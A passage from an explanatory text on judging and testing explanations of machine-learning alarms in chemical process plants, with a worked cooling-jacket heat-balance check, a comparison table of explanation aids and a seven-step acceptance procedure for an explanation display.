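Uncertainty estimates help an operator judge whether to believe the model's output. In conformal prediction, an engineer takes past cases that the model did not train on and finds the score that the true cause reached in about 95% of them. For a new alarm, the software lists every cause that scores at least that high. An operator can see from a long list that the model has not narrowed down the cause, but cannot see this from an attribution.

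The 95% is an average over all cases, and it holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. If a dangerous reaction accounts for one case in 100, the list could omit it every time and still meet the target. The engineer can set a separate cut-off for each fault, but a rare fault has few cases to base it on.

A physical cross-check adds evidence that the model may not have used. Suppose cooling water enters the reactor jacket at 20°C and leaves at 35°C, and the flow meter normally reads 2 kg/s. Water absorbs about 4.18 kJ per kilogram per degree, so the jacket removes 2 × 4.18 × 15, or about 125 kW. The meter reading then drops to 0.5 kg/s, but both water temperatures and the reactor temperature stay steady. At that flow, the jacket would remove only about 31 kW. If the reaction is still producing 125 kW, the reactor should be heating up, so the meter is probably wrong.

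Checking the flow reading against a heat balance can catch a stuck sensor that every check on the explanation misses. The heat balance needs a reasonable estimate of the heat from the reaction and a measurement of the incoming water's temperature, which the Tennessee Eastman plant lacks. It would be least reliable in a case like Louisville, where the contents decomposed in a way that management did not know was possible. Comparing the reading with a second flow meter requires no such estimate, but the two meters must not share a power supply or a blocked pipe.

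| Aid | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs contributed to this score? | Contains no evidence about the plant |
| Interpretable model | How does the model treat every input? | Hard to build from images and raw signals |
| Counterfactual | What change would alter the output? | The change may be unsafe in the plant |
| Uncertainty estimate | Is the model able to decide? | Unreliable for rare or new situations |
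| Physical or rule-based check | Do the readings make sense together? | Depends on extra sensors and known physics |

The last row is probably the most useful to an operator with two minutes, because it can show that an alarm or a reading is false. A developer with two weeks has time to use attributions and counterfactuals together.

### An acceptance procedure

A plant can turn these limits into a short document for each explanation display, signed before anyone uses it. The EXPLAIN Project found that designers treat the model and its explanation as separate things while operators often do not, so the document should set separate tests for each. For the reactor alarm, it could read as follows:

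1. **Reader and time.** The control-room operator on shift reads the explanation and has two minutes. Engineers may use it later for incident reviews.
2. **Permitted decisions.** The explanation may change the order in which the operator checks the equipment, and may raise the alarm's priority. Nobody may use it to silence an alarm, or to delay, bypass or adjust the shutdown.
3. **Tests of the model.** The safety engineer counts missed faults and false alarms on recorded and simulated upsets, reporting the most dangerous faults separately. The shutdown must pass its own tests with the classifier switched off.
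4. **Tests of the explanation.** The software must reproduce the known answers for simple models, keep the same leading inputs on repeated runs and agree with direct queries of the classifier. It must finish within five seconds, even during an alarm flood.
5. **Test with operators.** Operators handle the same simulated alarms with and without explanations, including stuck sensors and faults that the model misses. The plant rejects the display if operators dismiss more true alarms or accept more false all-clears with it. Too few wrong outputs to measure this counts as a failed test.
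6. **Records.** The plant stores the model version, settings, reference data and displayed explanation for every alarm.
7. **Withdrawal.** The software hides the explanation whenever a reading is outside its training range or a cross-check fails. The safety engineer withdraws it for all alarms after any retraining, sensor replacement or recipe change, and after any incident in which it misled someone. It returns only when it has passed steps 3 to 5 again.

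The alarm must keep working after an explanation is withdrawn, with the raw readings and the written procedure in the explanation's place. Operators should regularly practise working without explanations. Kotriwala and colleagues report that operators who lose confidence in advanced process controllers sometimes switch them off. Operators who have trained only with explanations might likewise switch off an alarm that arrives without one.
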